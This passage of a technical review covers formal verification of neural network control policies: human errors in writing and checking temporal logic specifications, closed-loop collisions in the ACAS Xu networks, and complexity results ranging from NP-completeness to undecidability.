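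Participants also often wrote $(\mathsf{G}\,\textit{red})\;\mathsf{U}\;\neg\textit{red}$, in which the first part requires the light to stay on forever and the second requires it to be off. A run in which the light is off at the start satisfies this formula, because "until" doesn't require its first part to hold if the second is already true. Greenman and colleagues therefore aren't quite right to call it unsatisfiable.

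Some of the errors came from ambiguous English. "Blue will turn on" can mean that blue is on now or later, or that it is off now and comes on later. Of the 285 formulas the 57 students wrote, 18 were correct under an unintended reading. Without them, the error rate would still be about 40%. The researchers' 28% error rate is less certain because they wrote only 58 formulas, two each.

More practice probably helps, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers did better than the students, but the two groups may differ in many other ways. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free online tutor that generates multiple-choice questions, explains each mistake and then asks more questions of the kind the learner gets wrong. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them incorrectly, and a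 missing or imagined "always" was again the most common error. But most of the tutor's wrong options come from errors the team already knew about, so learners had little chance to reveal new ones. Prasad and colleagues don't report whether users improved.

### Checking someone else's formula

A person who can't write a formula might still be able to check one. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from formal methods research groups. The formulas were in *signal temporal logic* (STL), which adds numerical thresholds and time windows to the temporal operators. For example, an STL formula can require that a height stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491.

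The participants looked at a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into any red players, who never moved. For each of 30 starting positions, participants saw a specification for blue's plans and chose one of three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins, no plan can meet it, or some plan that meets it loses. Participants earned more for correct answers.

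Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants did lean toward "valid". They were right more often than not on valid specifications, and wrong more often than not on specifications that let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. This is a poor way to check safety, because a single losing plan makes the specification wrong.

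Whether a specification appeared as a raw formula, indented English or a decision tree made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants preferred the English but were no more accurate with it, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole explanation for their mistakes. Participants more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 who knew the field well were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong.

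*STL: Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) then tested active learning, in which people work through problems instead of only reading about them. The title suggests that the task remained hard.

These experiments undermine the common argument that people can easily interpret temporal logic. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described formal specifications as interpretable by people, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors. The experiments don't show how often a faulty specification goes unnoticed in an engineering project, because the game was new to everyone, nobody had software to help, and a wrong answer cost less than a dollar. Siu and colleagues decline to apply their 45% figure to real robots. An engineering team would have colleagues to review the formula and time to test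 it, but it would also face much longer specifications, and it's hard to say which matters more.

One of their suggestions is to show people example runs alongside the formula. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) takes a similar approach to translating dangerous traffic situations from a standard for automated driving into STL. The researchers used a program called STL Debugger, in which the user writes a formula, inspects its meaning, often with plots or animations, and revises it if it doesn't match the intention. They report that the program helped even them, with their backgrounds in logic. This is encouraging, but they were assessing the tool on their own project, with no comparison group.

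### Formulas written by language models

A language model can translate a plain sentence into a formula, which spares the designer the most error-prone of the three tasks. The translator's measured accuracy depends on whether the test compares the text of the formulas or their meaning. The formulas $\neg\mathsf{F}\,\textit{hit}$ and $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\textit{hit}$ mean the same thing, but a test that requires an exact text match would count one as wrong if the other were the reference answer. The correct and incorrect versions of the button rule differ by a single $\mathsf{G}$, so the dangerous version would get a nearly perfect score on a test of text similarity.

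Meaning is the better standard, and it is practical for linear temporal logic because an algorithm can decide whether two formulas are equivalent. Greenman and colleagues used such a check on their students' formulas. The check needs a correct formula for comparison. A test set has one for every sentence, but a designer with a new requirement doesn't, and has to read the model's formula and judge whether it expresses the requirement. With a good translator, the designer therefore checks a formula instead of writing one, a task like the one Siu and colleagues studied.

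Prasad and colleagues decided against using language models in their tutor as a precaution, because the English version of a formula must never be wrong. Their translator uses fixed rules, which they admit can produce awkward sentences like "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds". They do not report how often current language models make mistakes.

### The ACAS Xu networks

In the errors so far, the formula doesn't match the sentence. A formula can also match its sentence and still fail to ensure what the designer cares about. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder.

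The designers modelled the problem as a Markov decision process and computed a table of advice. The table was so large that researchers trained neural networks to approximate it in about a thousandth of the space. This early prototype consists of 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude (nine values). Each network takes in the distance to the intruder, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. Its output is a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning no action is needed.

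Researchers checked these networks against a short list of single-decision properties, and the networks became a standard benchmark for verifiers. One property, $\phi_3$, requires the network to advise a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Single-decision properties leave out the aircraft's motion, so satisfying every property on the list doesn't establish that the aircraft avoid each other.

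Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the closed loop instead. They counted it as a collision when the two aircraft were at the same altitude and less than 500 feet (about 150 metres) apart horizontally. Starting from all such states, they worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only the earlier states in which the networks would have given the advice that led to the collision. If the search reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, it has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

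To keep the search finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. A collision in the rounded system might not occur in the real one, so they replayed each candidate collision on the original networks without rounding. If the collision disappeared, they made the grid finer and searched again.

The assumptions favoured the system. Both aircraft fly at constant speed, the intruder flies straight, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft using the system follows all advice exactly and at once. Even so, the search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the collisions also occurred with the original networks.

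In one collision, the system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. The robot that brakes fully at the half-metre line and still hits the wall fails in the same way. In another, the intruder approaches from behind and the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path, but the system turns it back into that path. A third collision follows a sudden switch from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment, the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but very different inputs to a network. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

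Many of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for faster aircraft. They succeeded for speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Between 950 and 1,000, they again found a collision with the original networks, at 964 feet per second. The successful proof applies only to the system with rounding, and they state that it doesn't show that the original networks are safe. It also checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot danger circle in about 0.4 seconds, so they could enter and leave it between checks. Bak and Tran say that one could extend the method to continuous time.

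Random testing finds some of these failures, but not the more surprising ones. With both aircraft at the same altitude, Bak and Tran's simulations produced about one collision per 88,000 encounters. In 150 million such encounters, no aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second collided, while the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. Earlier evaluations of the system had counted near-collisions with and without it in many simulated encounters. A system can do well on that measure and still cause some collisions that would not have happened without it, as with the intruder from behind.

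This one case shows that a sensible list of single-decision properties doesn't guarantee a safe closed loop. It doesn't show how often such lists fail, and because these networks were an early prototype, the collisions are weak evidence about later versions of ACAS Xu. The gap between single-decision properties and closed-loop safety remains, however. In the 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues, all but three of the verification methods in the main table analyse one decision at a time.

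### Specifications from data

If people write incomplete rules, a program might fill the gaps from experience. The method of Marchesini and colleagues does this by turning unsafe states reached in training into new properties. Someone still has to decide which events count as unsafe and how wide a range of similar inputs each new property should cover. The last action is also not always to blame, because the robot may already have been in a state it could not recover from. In that case, the useful rule would concern a decision made several steps earlier.

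Ambadkar (2026), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, addresses specifications that are correct but too coarse to learn from. "Reach the exit", for example, leaves out a pit along the way that the agent can't escape. His program AUTOSPEC breaks the task into a graph of subgoals, and when training fails, it examines the failed runs to find the subgoal responsible. It can then make that subgoal's conditions more precise, add a waypoint, split the starting region or look for another route.

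Ambadkar states that the refined specification is guaranteed to remain true to the user's original intent. The program has access only to the formula, so the guarantee is presumably that any behaviour meeting the new specification also meets the old one. If the user forgot to mention pedestrians, the refined specification may omit them too. The program makes the specification easier to learn, but the user still has to include everything important in the first version.

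Users can also start from a finished policy and say what they would change. *Generating Explainable Counterfactual Policies through Temporal Logic Queries*, by Lequen, Legrand-Lixon and Saulières, lets users write these changes as formulas over runs of finite length. In one example, an agent takes the shortest path along the edge of a cliff, and the user asks what it would do if it also had to collect a treasure or keep away from the edge. The method doesn't need the reward that produced the original policy. It trains a set of alternatives that satisfy the user's wishes to different degrees while changing the agent's action in as few states as possible. The definitions assume an environment without randomness. The user still has to write the formulas and choose among the resulting policies, and someone has to label which squares count as safe.

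Lequen and colleagues call this logic "formal yet intuitive" and more readable than a reward function, but one of their examples suggests otherwise. It describes a reward signal that penalises the agent the first time it spends two steps in a row on unsafe squares. The formula printed for it, in the notation used here, is $\mathsf{G}(\neg\textit{safe}\wedge\mathsf{X}\,\neg\textit{safe})$, which requires the agent to be on an unsafe square at every step. The intended rule has another negation directly after the $\mathsf{G}$.

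## Complexity proofs for a single decision: growth with the state and the network

Suppose a designer avoids all these mistakes and writes exactly the right rule. Someone still has to check the policy against it, and the simplest rules to check are those about one decision. The verifier receives a network $f$, an input set $X$ and a violating output set $Y$, where lists of linear inequalities describe both sets. It has to decide whether

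$$\text{there is an } x\in X \text{ with } f(x)\in Y .$$

No known algorithm answers this question quickly for every network, although the environment plays no part in it.

### Building a formula into a network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, offered a proof that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in both halves of the proof and repaired them, so the conclusion stands. The repairs also help explain why the problem is hard.

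The first half has to show that every violation has a short proof. Sälzer and Lange use a list of which ReLU units are on and which are off. For any such list, the network is linear, and so is the condition that each unit is on or off as listed. Finding a violating input that fits the list is then a *linear program*, a type of problem that computers can solve in polynomial time. The violating input itself could serve as the proof if it were short enough, but inputs are real numbers, which can have endlessly many digits, and Katz and colleagues didn't show that every violation has an input of manageable length. A standard theorem about linear programs shows that it does.

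The second half has to show that the problem is at least as hard as *3SAT*, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses that must all be true, and a clause is true if at least one of its three terms is. Each term is a yes-or-no variable or its negation. The question is whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. Sälzer and Lange use an example with four variables and three clauses:

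1. At least one of $X_0$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ is true.
2. $X_1$ is true, or $X_0$ is false, or $X_2$ is false.
3. $X_2$ is true, or $X_3$ is true, or $X_1$ is false.

The matching network has one input $x_i$ between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A negated variable becomes $1-x_i$. Let $c_j$ be the sum of the three terms in clause $j$. Then $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-c_j)$ is 1 if all three terms are 0 and 0 if at least one term is 1, so one unit per clause is enough to detect a false clause.

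The proof works only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. Linear inequalities can't enforce this, because any set of them that allows both 0 and 1 also allows everything in between. Katz and colleagues added units that were supposed to reject the values in between, but Sälzer and Lange show that these units accept every value from 0 to 1. This breaks the proof, because if every input is ½, each clause adds up to 1.5 and counts as true, so the network would have a violating input for every formula, including contradictory ones.

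The repair uses the distance between an input and ½, which two units can compute as $\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12-x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i-\tfrac12)$. Between 0 and 1, this distance reaches its maximum of ½ only at the two ends. The complete network needs one hidden layer of 11 units and computes

$$y=\sum_{i=0}^{3}\left|x_i-\tfrac12\right|-\sum_{j=1}^{3}\mathrm{ReLU}(1-c_j).$$

The first sum is at most 2, and the second can only lower $y$. So $y$ reaches 2 exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The input (1, 1, 0, 1) satisfies the formula and gives $y = 2$. The input (0, 1, 0, 0) makes the third clause false and gives $y = 1$. Setting all inputs to ½ gives $y = 0$.

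If outputs with $y\ge 2$ count as violations, the network has a violation exactly when the formula has a solution, so verifying the network also decides whether the formula can be solved. Translating a formula into a network takes little time, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also give a fast way to solve 3SAT and, through it, every problem in NP.

Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard even if each unit has at most two inputs, or if all weights and biases come from a set of three numbers (zero, one positive and one negative). The problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLU units has a fixed maximum.

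The theorem relies on networks that encode logic puzzles, which robot policies aren't trained to do, so it doesn't show that any particular trained policy is hard to verify. It does have a consequence for certificates. A single bad input is always a short proof that a policy is unsafe, but if every safe policy had a comparably short proof of safety, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers consider unlikely.

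### Counting the on-off patterns

A network with $n$ ReLU units has up to $2^n$ on-off patterns, and the most direct algorithm solves one linear program for each. Katz and colleagues note that general-purpose solvers show this exponential growth in practice as well as in theory. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which allows about $2\times10^{90}$ patterns.

Most of these patterns never occur. With two inputs, the points where a unit in the first layer switches on form a straight line, and 64 lines divide the plane into at most 2,081 pieces. A first layer of 64 units therefore has at most that many patterns, not $2^{64}$. With three inputs the maximum is 43,745. In general, a network with $d$ inputs and $h$ hidden layers of $n$ units has at most on the order of $n^{hd}$ patterns, so for small $d$ and $h$ a program can go through them all.

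The number of inputs is in the exponent of the running time. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is essentially unavoidable under the *exponential time hypothesis*, the assumption that 3SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP but also widely used.

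Some questions about networks can be answered by algorithms that take, say, $2^d\times n^2$ steps, where adding inputs increases the time steeply but doesn't raise the power of $n$, the network's size. For example, checking whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives two different inputs the same output takes about $(d+1)^d$ times a polynomial in $n$. Froese and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm of this kind can decide whether a network ever produces a positive output.

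Their proof translates a graph problem into a network. Each node of the graph has one of $k$ colours, and the problem is to decide whether the graph contains $k$ nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other. The network has only $k$ inputs, one for each colour, and each input's value represents a chosen node of that colour. The numbers representing the nodes have distinct pairwise sums, so the sum of two inputs identifies a pair of nodes and hence a possible edge. The network's highest output is $k+\binom{k}{2}$ if the $k$ nodes exist and at least 1 lower if they don't. A fast algorithm for networks with few inputs would therefore find small groups of mutually connected nodes faster than the hypothesis allows.

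Approximating a network's highest output to within any constant factor is also NP-hard. Froese and colleagues prove NP-hardness even for networks with a single input, provided the number of layers can grow.

For realistic policies, both ways of counting patterns give numbers far too large to check one by one. One of the navigation policies in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* has 17 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units. The limit based on units is $2^{128}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$, and the limit based on inputs is larger still, at $64^{34}$. Verifiers that succeed on such networks must therefore avoid checking most of the patterns.

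### Branch and bound

Many verifiers use *branch and bound*. They compute an output range for a box of inputs and, if the result is inconclusive, split the box and repeat on each part.

A network takes one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which is the absolute value of $x$. The rule is that the output must never exceed 1.5.

1. *Bound.* Each of the two units outputs something between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This is inconclusive, because the range includes values above 1.5. The true maximum is 1, but the calculation ignores the fact that the two units can't both be on at once.
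2. *Branch.* Split the inputs at 0.
3. *Bound again.* From −1 to 0, the first unit is always off and the sum lies between 0 and 1. From 0 to 1, the second unit is always off and the range is the same. Both halves are safe, so the policy is safe.

For the robot in front of the wall, the verifier computes a range for each of the three scores. If the lowest possible score for left is above the highest possible score for forward, the box is safe. If the lowest possible score for forward is above the highest possible scores for both left and right, the robot drives forward from every input in the box. If neither condition holds, the verifier has to split the box. The survey by Marzari and colleagues also describes this splitting, but its formal definition has no inconclusive case. It counts a policy as violating exactly when the whole computed range lies inside the violating set. Read literally,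 that definition would pass a policy that makes the robot drive into the wall from half of the inputs.

Smaller boxes give tighter ranges, but the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Dividing each input's range into ten cells produces 100 boxes for 2 inputs, $10^{13}$ for the 13 inputs of the wheeled robot and $10^{17}$ for the 17 inputs of the navigation policy, and would produce $10^{22}$ for a policy with 22 inputs. At a million boxes per second, processing them all would take about four months for 13 inputs, 3,000 years for 17 and 300 million years for 22.

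This is the computation needed to split everything evenly, which branch and bound does only in the worst case. If the policy's output strongly favors turning whenever a wall is ahead, a few large boxes may be enough. A verifier can also stop as soon as it finds a violation. Boxes near the border between turning and driving forward take the most computation.

Better bounds also reduce the splitting. In the example above, a verifier can replace each unit with a straight line that is never below it. Between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is at most $(x+1)/2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ is at most $(1-x)/2$. The two lines add up to 1, which proves the rule without any splitting. The survey by Marzari and colleagues describes several leading tools that combine such *linear relaxations* with branch and bound.

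A verifier can also split on the units instead of the inputs, treating each unit as on in one case and off in the other. With $n$ units, this takes at most $2^n$ cases and always ends with an answer. Over a small box of inputs, many units stay on or stay off throughout and need no split. Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues, avoids more splits by letting its candidate solution temporarily break the ReLU rule at some units. It repairs these units one at a time and splits a unit only when repairs fail. In their experiments, many units were irrelevant to the property being checked, which shrank the search by a factor of ten or more. They proved several properties of the 300-unit ACAS Xu networks, whereas earlier specialised tools had handled 10 to 20 hidden units.

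### How many inputs violate the rule

A designer choosing between two unsafe policies will want to compare their violation rates, meaning the share of inputs $x\in X$ for which $f(x)\in Y$. Counting requires a finite number of inputs, so Marzari and colleagues round them to a grid. With steps of 0.01, the grid for their small two-input example has 10,201 points.

Their exact method uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a box contains a violating input and whether it contains a safe one. If the box has no violating input, its violation rate is 0%. If it has no safe input, the rate is 100%. If it has both, the method cuts the box in half and repeats the checks on each half, until every part is entirely safe or entirely violating. Adding up the sizes of the violating parts gives 8,951 points, or 87.7% of the total.

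Counting violating inputs exactly takes more work than finding one, because the method has to follow the whole border between safe and violating inputs. With two inputs, the border is a curve that passes through perhaps a few hundred grid cells. With five inputs and the same spacing, it is a four-dimensional surface that can pass through around $100^4$ cells, or a hundred million. Marzari and colleagues got exact counts for networks with two inputs, but not for networks with five, even after 24 hours.

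Their proof that counting violations is #P-complete needs a translation from 3SAT that matches a formula's solutions one to one with violating inputs. Counting the solutions of 3SAT formulas is a standard #P-complete problem, so a fast way to count violations would also give a fast way to count those solutions. The NP-completeness of finding a violation isn't enough to prove this, because a translation can preserve whether a solution exists without preserving how many there are. It might, for example, turn one solution of a formula into a thousand violating inputs.

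Marzari and colleagues simplify the construction by Katz and colleagues by allowing only the inputs 0 and 1. The original construction needs this restriction because it doesn't reject the values in between, but the repaired network works without it. The example formula above has 16 possible assignments. Each clause rules out two, with no overlap, which leaves 10 solutions. The repaired network's output reaches 2 at exactly those 10 points in the box.

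For the same network, the violation rate can depend heavily on the grid. If input values can only be 0 or 1, the rate is 10 in 16, or 62.5%. In steps of 0.01, it is 10 in about 104 million, or roughly one in ten million. Over the continuous box, it is zero, although violating inputs exist. Marzari and colleagues regard rounding to a grid as harmless in practice because computers store numbers with limited precision. That seems reasonable when the violating inputs fill whole regions, as in the 87.7% example, but a tiny violation rate on a coarse grid deserves more suspicion. For larger networks, Marzari and colleagues replace the exact count with a randomised estimate that has a stated confidence.

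### Is the violation rate a probability of failure?

Marzari and colleagues suggest that one can also read the violation rate as the probability of violating the rule. This is correct if someone draws inputs uniformly from $X$, so that each is equally likely. A running policy meets inputs with some other distribution $\mu$, which depends on the environment and on the policy's own earlier actions. Its probability of failure per relevant decision is

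$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[f(x)\in Y\big],$$

and this can be far above or below the violation rate. If the violating inputs make up 0.1% of $X$ but the robot spends a fifth of its time among them, it fails in 20% of its decisions. If it never goes near them, it never fails.

The meaning of "uniformly" depends on how the designer measures the inputs. Suppose a robot makes the wrong decision whenever an obstacle is closer than 0.1 metres, and its sensor covers distances up to 1 metre. The violation rate is 10%. If the policy received the square of the distance instead, the same behaviour would have a rate of 1%. Large input sets also contain combinations of laser readings that no real arrangement of walls could produce, and these count as much as any others towards the rate.

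*Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares the rate with how policies behave when run. In the simpler environment, an agent moves on a grid and must not step towards an obstacle that its sensors detect, so every violation is a collision. Each of the 25 policies tested ran for about 120,000 actions without a collision. A verifier nevertheless found violating inputs for every policy, with average rates between 0.05% and 0.09%. If even a tenth of the actions had involved inputs drawn uniformly from the input set, one would expect at least six collisions per policy.

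When the researchers started the agents near the violating inputs, collisions occurred at rates of about 1% to 2%. The violations were therefore real, but the policies rarely or never reached them from ordinary starting points. Noise in the position readings may be part of the reason. The researchers describe it as Gaussian, which would make readings near the centre of a cell the most common, while the verifier gives the edges equal weight.

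The robot navigation policies showed a similar difference. Five of them collided in 1% to 2% of runs in ordinary tests, but in 17% to 23% of runs that started near their own violating inputs. To check whether these places were difficult for any robot, the researchers started the other four policies near the first policy's violating inputs. Those four collided in only 1% to 3% of runs, so the weak spots were specific to the individual network.

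These results also make it hard to convert the violation rate into a collision rate. The five policies had violation rates between 0.8% and 2.8%. If inputs were independent and uniformly drawn, a 1% rate would mean at least one violation in 63% of runs with 100 relevant decisions. The actual collision rates were far lower, although a violation doesn't always cause a collision in this environment.

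The violation rate may still be useful for comparing policies, but the evidence is mixed. Among four policies trained with a different algorithm, those with higher violation rates also collided more often when started near their violating inputs. The policy with the lowest rate collided in 12% of these runs, and the policy with the highest rate collided in 34%. The first five policies showed no such pattern, and nine policies are too few to tell which result is typical.

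A designer could turn the violation rate into a safety guarantee by showing that no input in $X$ occurs more than $c$ times as often as it would under uniform sampling. The probability of failure is then at most $c$ times that rate. With $c=10$ and a rate of 0.09%, that is at most 0.9%. But $c$ tends to be enormous when each input has many components. If each of the robot's 13 readings stays in one half of its range, the robot uses only 1 part in $2^{13}$ of the box, so $c$ is at least 8,192 and, at the same violation rate, the bound exceeds 100%.

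A proof that $X$ contains no violating input guarantees that the probability of breaking the single-decision rule on $X$ is zero for every $\mu$. The designer therefore doesn't need to know which inputs the policy will receive.

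## Complexity proofs for many decisions: growth with the horizon

A policy can pass every check on its single decisions and still crash, like the robot that brakes fully at the half-metre line. To rule this out, a verifier has to follow the policy and its environment through a series of steps. Let $f$ be the policy and $g$ the environment. One turn of the closed loop takes the state $s$ to

$$F(s)=g\big(s,f(s)\big),$$

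and after $t$ steps the robot is in the state $F^t(s_0)$, meaning $F$ applied $t$ times to the starting state. The verifier has to decide whether

$$\text{there are } s_0\in X_0 \text{ and } t\le k \text{ with } F^t(s_0)\in S_{\text{unsafe}} .$$

How much computation this takes as $k$ grows depends mostly on whether the states consist of real numbers or are rows in a table.

### Unrolling the closed loop

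Suppose the environment is piecewise linear, as a ReLU network is. Then $k$ steps of the loop amount to one large network, with $k$ copies of the policy and the environment joined end to end. Building this network is called *unrolling*. Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, unroll the loop into a *mixed-integer linear program*, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU unit needs one such variable, $\delta$, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. If the unit's weighted sum $x$ always lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, four inequalities describe its output $y$:

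$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge x,\qquad y\le u\,\delta,\qquad y\le x-l\,(1-\delta).$$

With $\delta=1$ they force $y=x$, and with $\delta=0$ they force $y=0$.

The test case was a pendulum that a policy had to hold upright. One step produced a program with 246 on-off variables, and $k$ steps produced about $246k$. The size of the program grows linearly with the horizon, but the number of ways to set its on-off variables grows exponentially. A policy with $n$ ReLU units has up to $2^{nk}$ on-off patterns over $k$ steps. For the navigation policy with 128 units, that is up to about $10^{38}$ patterns for one decision and $10^{385}$ for ten.

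A small state dimension helps less with many decisions than with one. A layer of 64 units with two inputs has at most 2,081 patterns. If the state has two variables and the environment is linear, the region of states that produces each pattern can split into up to 2,081 regions at the next step, so the upper bound after ten steps is $2081^{10}$, or about $10^{33}$. Most of these patterns will never occur from a given set of starting states, but the bound no longer guarantees that a program can enumerate the ones that do.

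The environment can also add units. The pendulum's equations contain a sine, which isn't piecewise linear, so the researchers trained small networks to approximate the non-linear parts. They note that longer horizons require better approximations. A more serious problem is that they allow the error to be measured as an average over sample points. A proof then covers only the approximate pendulum, and the real one could still fall where the approximation is poor.

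### One bad path is enough

So far each action has had one outcome. Suppose instead that the robot's wheels may slip, so that at each step it goes straight, drifts left or drifts right. With three possible outcomes per step, there are 59,049 paths over 10 steps and about 3.5 billion over 20. In general, $b$ possible outcomes per step give $b^k$ paths over $k$ steps.

Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, model an environment by listing its possible responses without giving them probabilities, so a safe policy has to be safe on every path. They prove that checking whether a policy stays safe for $k$ steps is coNP-complete, the same complexity as checking a single decision.

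The problem is in coNP because a violation has a short proof, consisting of a starting state and the environment's $k$ responses. Checking it only requires replaying that one path, however many others there are. As with a single decision, the membership argument must also show that some violating starting state can be written with polynomially many digits, which follows from the encoding as a mixed-integer program. The problem is coNP-hard even for one step. If the environment only copies the policy's output into the state, asking whether the next state can be unsafe is the same as asking whether the network has a violating output. The hardness proof relies on a construction by Katz and colleagues, and it holds with the version repaired by Sälzer and Lange.

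Checking a thousand decisions is thus in the same complexity class as checking one, but it can take much longer. The class doesn't reflect polynomial differences in problem size, and the unrolled network is a thousand times larger. If an algorithm takes time exponential in the network's size, its worst-case time is exponential in $nk$.

The verifier can handle the $b^k$ paths in two ways. It can write one program with $b$ extra binary variables for each step, exactly one of which must be 1, and let the solver choose the responses. The size of this program is proportional to $k\times b$ times the size of the system. Alternatively, the verifier can write a separate, smaller program for each path and can solve these $b^k$ programs in parallel.

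Akintunde and colleagues tried both methods on VerticalCAS, a system that advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. With three possible pilot responses and six steps, the second method produced 729 programs, the largest with about 21,000 constraints. The first method's single program had about 22,000 constraints, but the separate programs were usually faster to solve. The proof covers only the three accelerations in the model, while a real pilot can choose any acceleration within a range.

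The tested rule requires the aircraft to be outside the danger region after exactly $k$ steps. At one starting speed, the aircraft spent four steps in the danger region and then left it, so checking only a later step would not have caught this. Verifying that the aircraft stays safe throughout requires checking the rule at every step from 1 to $k$, which multiplies the work by at most $k$.

### Rules about what might happen

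Computation tree logic can express rules that combine "on every path" with "on some path". For example, a rule can require that at every step of every path, a delivery robot has some continuation that reaches its charger within the next five steps. Since the policy is fixed, these continuations differ only in how the environment responds. The rule therefore requires that the robot could still reach the charger with luck, which is weaker than requiring that it could get there by choosing other actions.

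To refute this rule, the verifier has to find a state from which *every* continuation misses the charger, so one such path isn't enough. With three responses per step, there are 243 continuations of five steps. The encoding needs a separate copy of the next state for each of the $b$ responses, then $b$ copies of the following state for each of those, and so on. Even before the solver tries any on-off patterns, the encoding's size can reach the order of $k\times b^k$ times the size of the system.

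The rules that take a lot of computation to verify are therefore those that require something to hold on some path. A verifier looks for violations, and such a rule is violated only if every path fails. A plain safety rule must hold on every path, so one bad path is enough to prove a violation.

For rules that mix the two up to a fixed number of steps, Akintunde and colleagues prove that verification is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. The proof uses *quantified Boolean formulas*, which are statements such as "for every value of $x_1$ there is a value of $x_2$ such that the following clauses are true". Deciding whether such statements are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. The translation works as follows:

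1. The state has one entry for each variable, and at the start none of them has a value.
2. At each step the policy picks the next variable without a value, and the environment responds by making it true or false. Two responses per step give one path for every combination of values.
3. Once every variable has a value, the policy's network counts the true clauses, much as the network for the 3SAT formula did.
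4. The rule copies the statement's beginning, with "on every path" for each "for every" and "on some path" for each "there is". It ends by requiring that all clauses be true.

A safety rule corresponds to a statement whose only quantifiers are "for every", and the policy satisfies the rule exactly when that statement is true. Checking the rule therefore stays in coNP.

They also prove that the problem is in *coNEXPTIME*, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, because the encoding is exponentially large. This upper bound doesn't match the lower bound and may be higher than necessary. From a single starting state, a program can explore the tree of paths one branch at a time, storing only the current branch, which takes a polynomial amount of memory.

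### Removing the horizon

Without a horizon, the question is whether the loop ever reaches an unsafe state. Akintunde and colleagues prove that this is *undecidable*, so no algorithm, however long it runs, can answer it correctly for every policy and environment.

Their proof makes the closed loop simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a finite number of states and an endless tape of cells, each holding a symbol. At each step, a head reads one cell, writes a symbol there and moves one cell left or right. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it eventually halts.

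Four numbers are enough to describe the machine at any moment: its internal state, the symbol under the head, and the contents of the tape on either side. If the only symbols are 0, 1 and 2, the tape on one side can be a decimal fraction with the nearest cell first. Suppose the cells to the right contain 2, 0 and 1, which gives 0.201, and the cells to the left give 0.12. The head writes a 1 and moves right:

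- Multiplying 0.201 by 10 gives 2.01. The whole part, 2, is the new symbol under the head, and 0.01 remains on the right.
- The 1 that the head has just written joins the left side, which becomes (1 + 0.12) / 10 = 0.112.

All of this is linear except taking the whole part of a number, which jumps from 1 to 2 as the number reaches 2. A ReLU network's output can't jump, but it can rise gradually between 1.23 and 2, because no digit is larger than 2 and so the number never falls in that gap. If "the machine has halted" counts as unsafe, the loop is unsafe exactly when the machine halts.

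The imitation can take place entirely in the environment, with a policy that always chooses the same action, or entirely in the policy, with an environment that copies the policy's output. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, use the second version to imitate a *two-counter machine*, a numbered list of instructions that can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, or jump to another line if it is zero. Whether such a machine halts is also undecidable. The state consists of three numbers, the current line and the two counters, and the only starting state is (0, 0, 0). A network with six hidden layers and whole-number weights computes the next state. One hidden layer is enough if the number of state variables may grow. The problem therefore remains undecidable even when the environment is simple and either the network is shallow or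 the state has only three variables.

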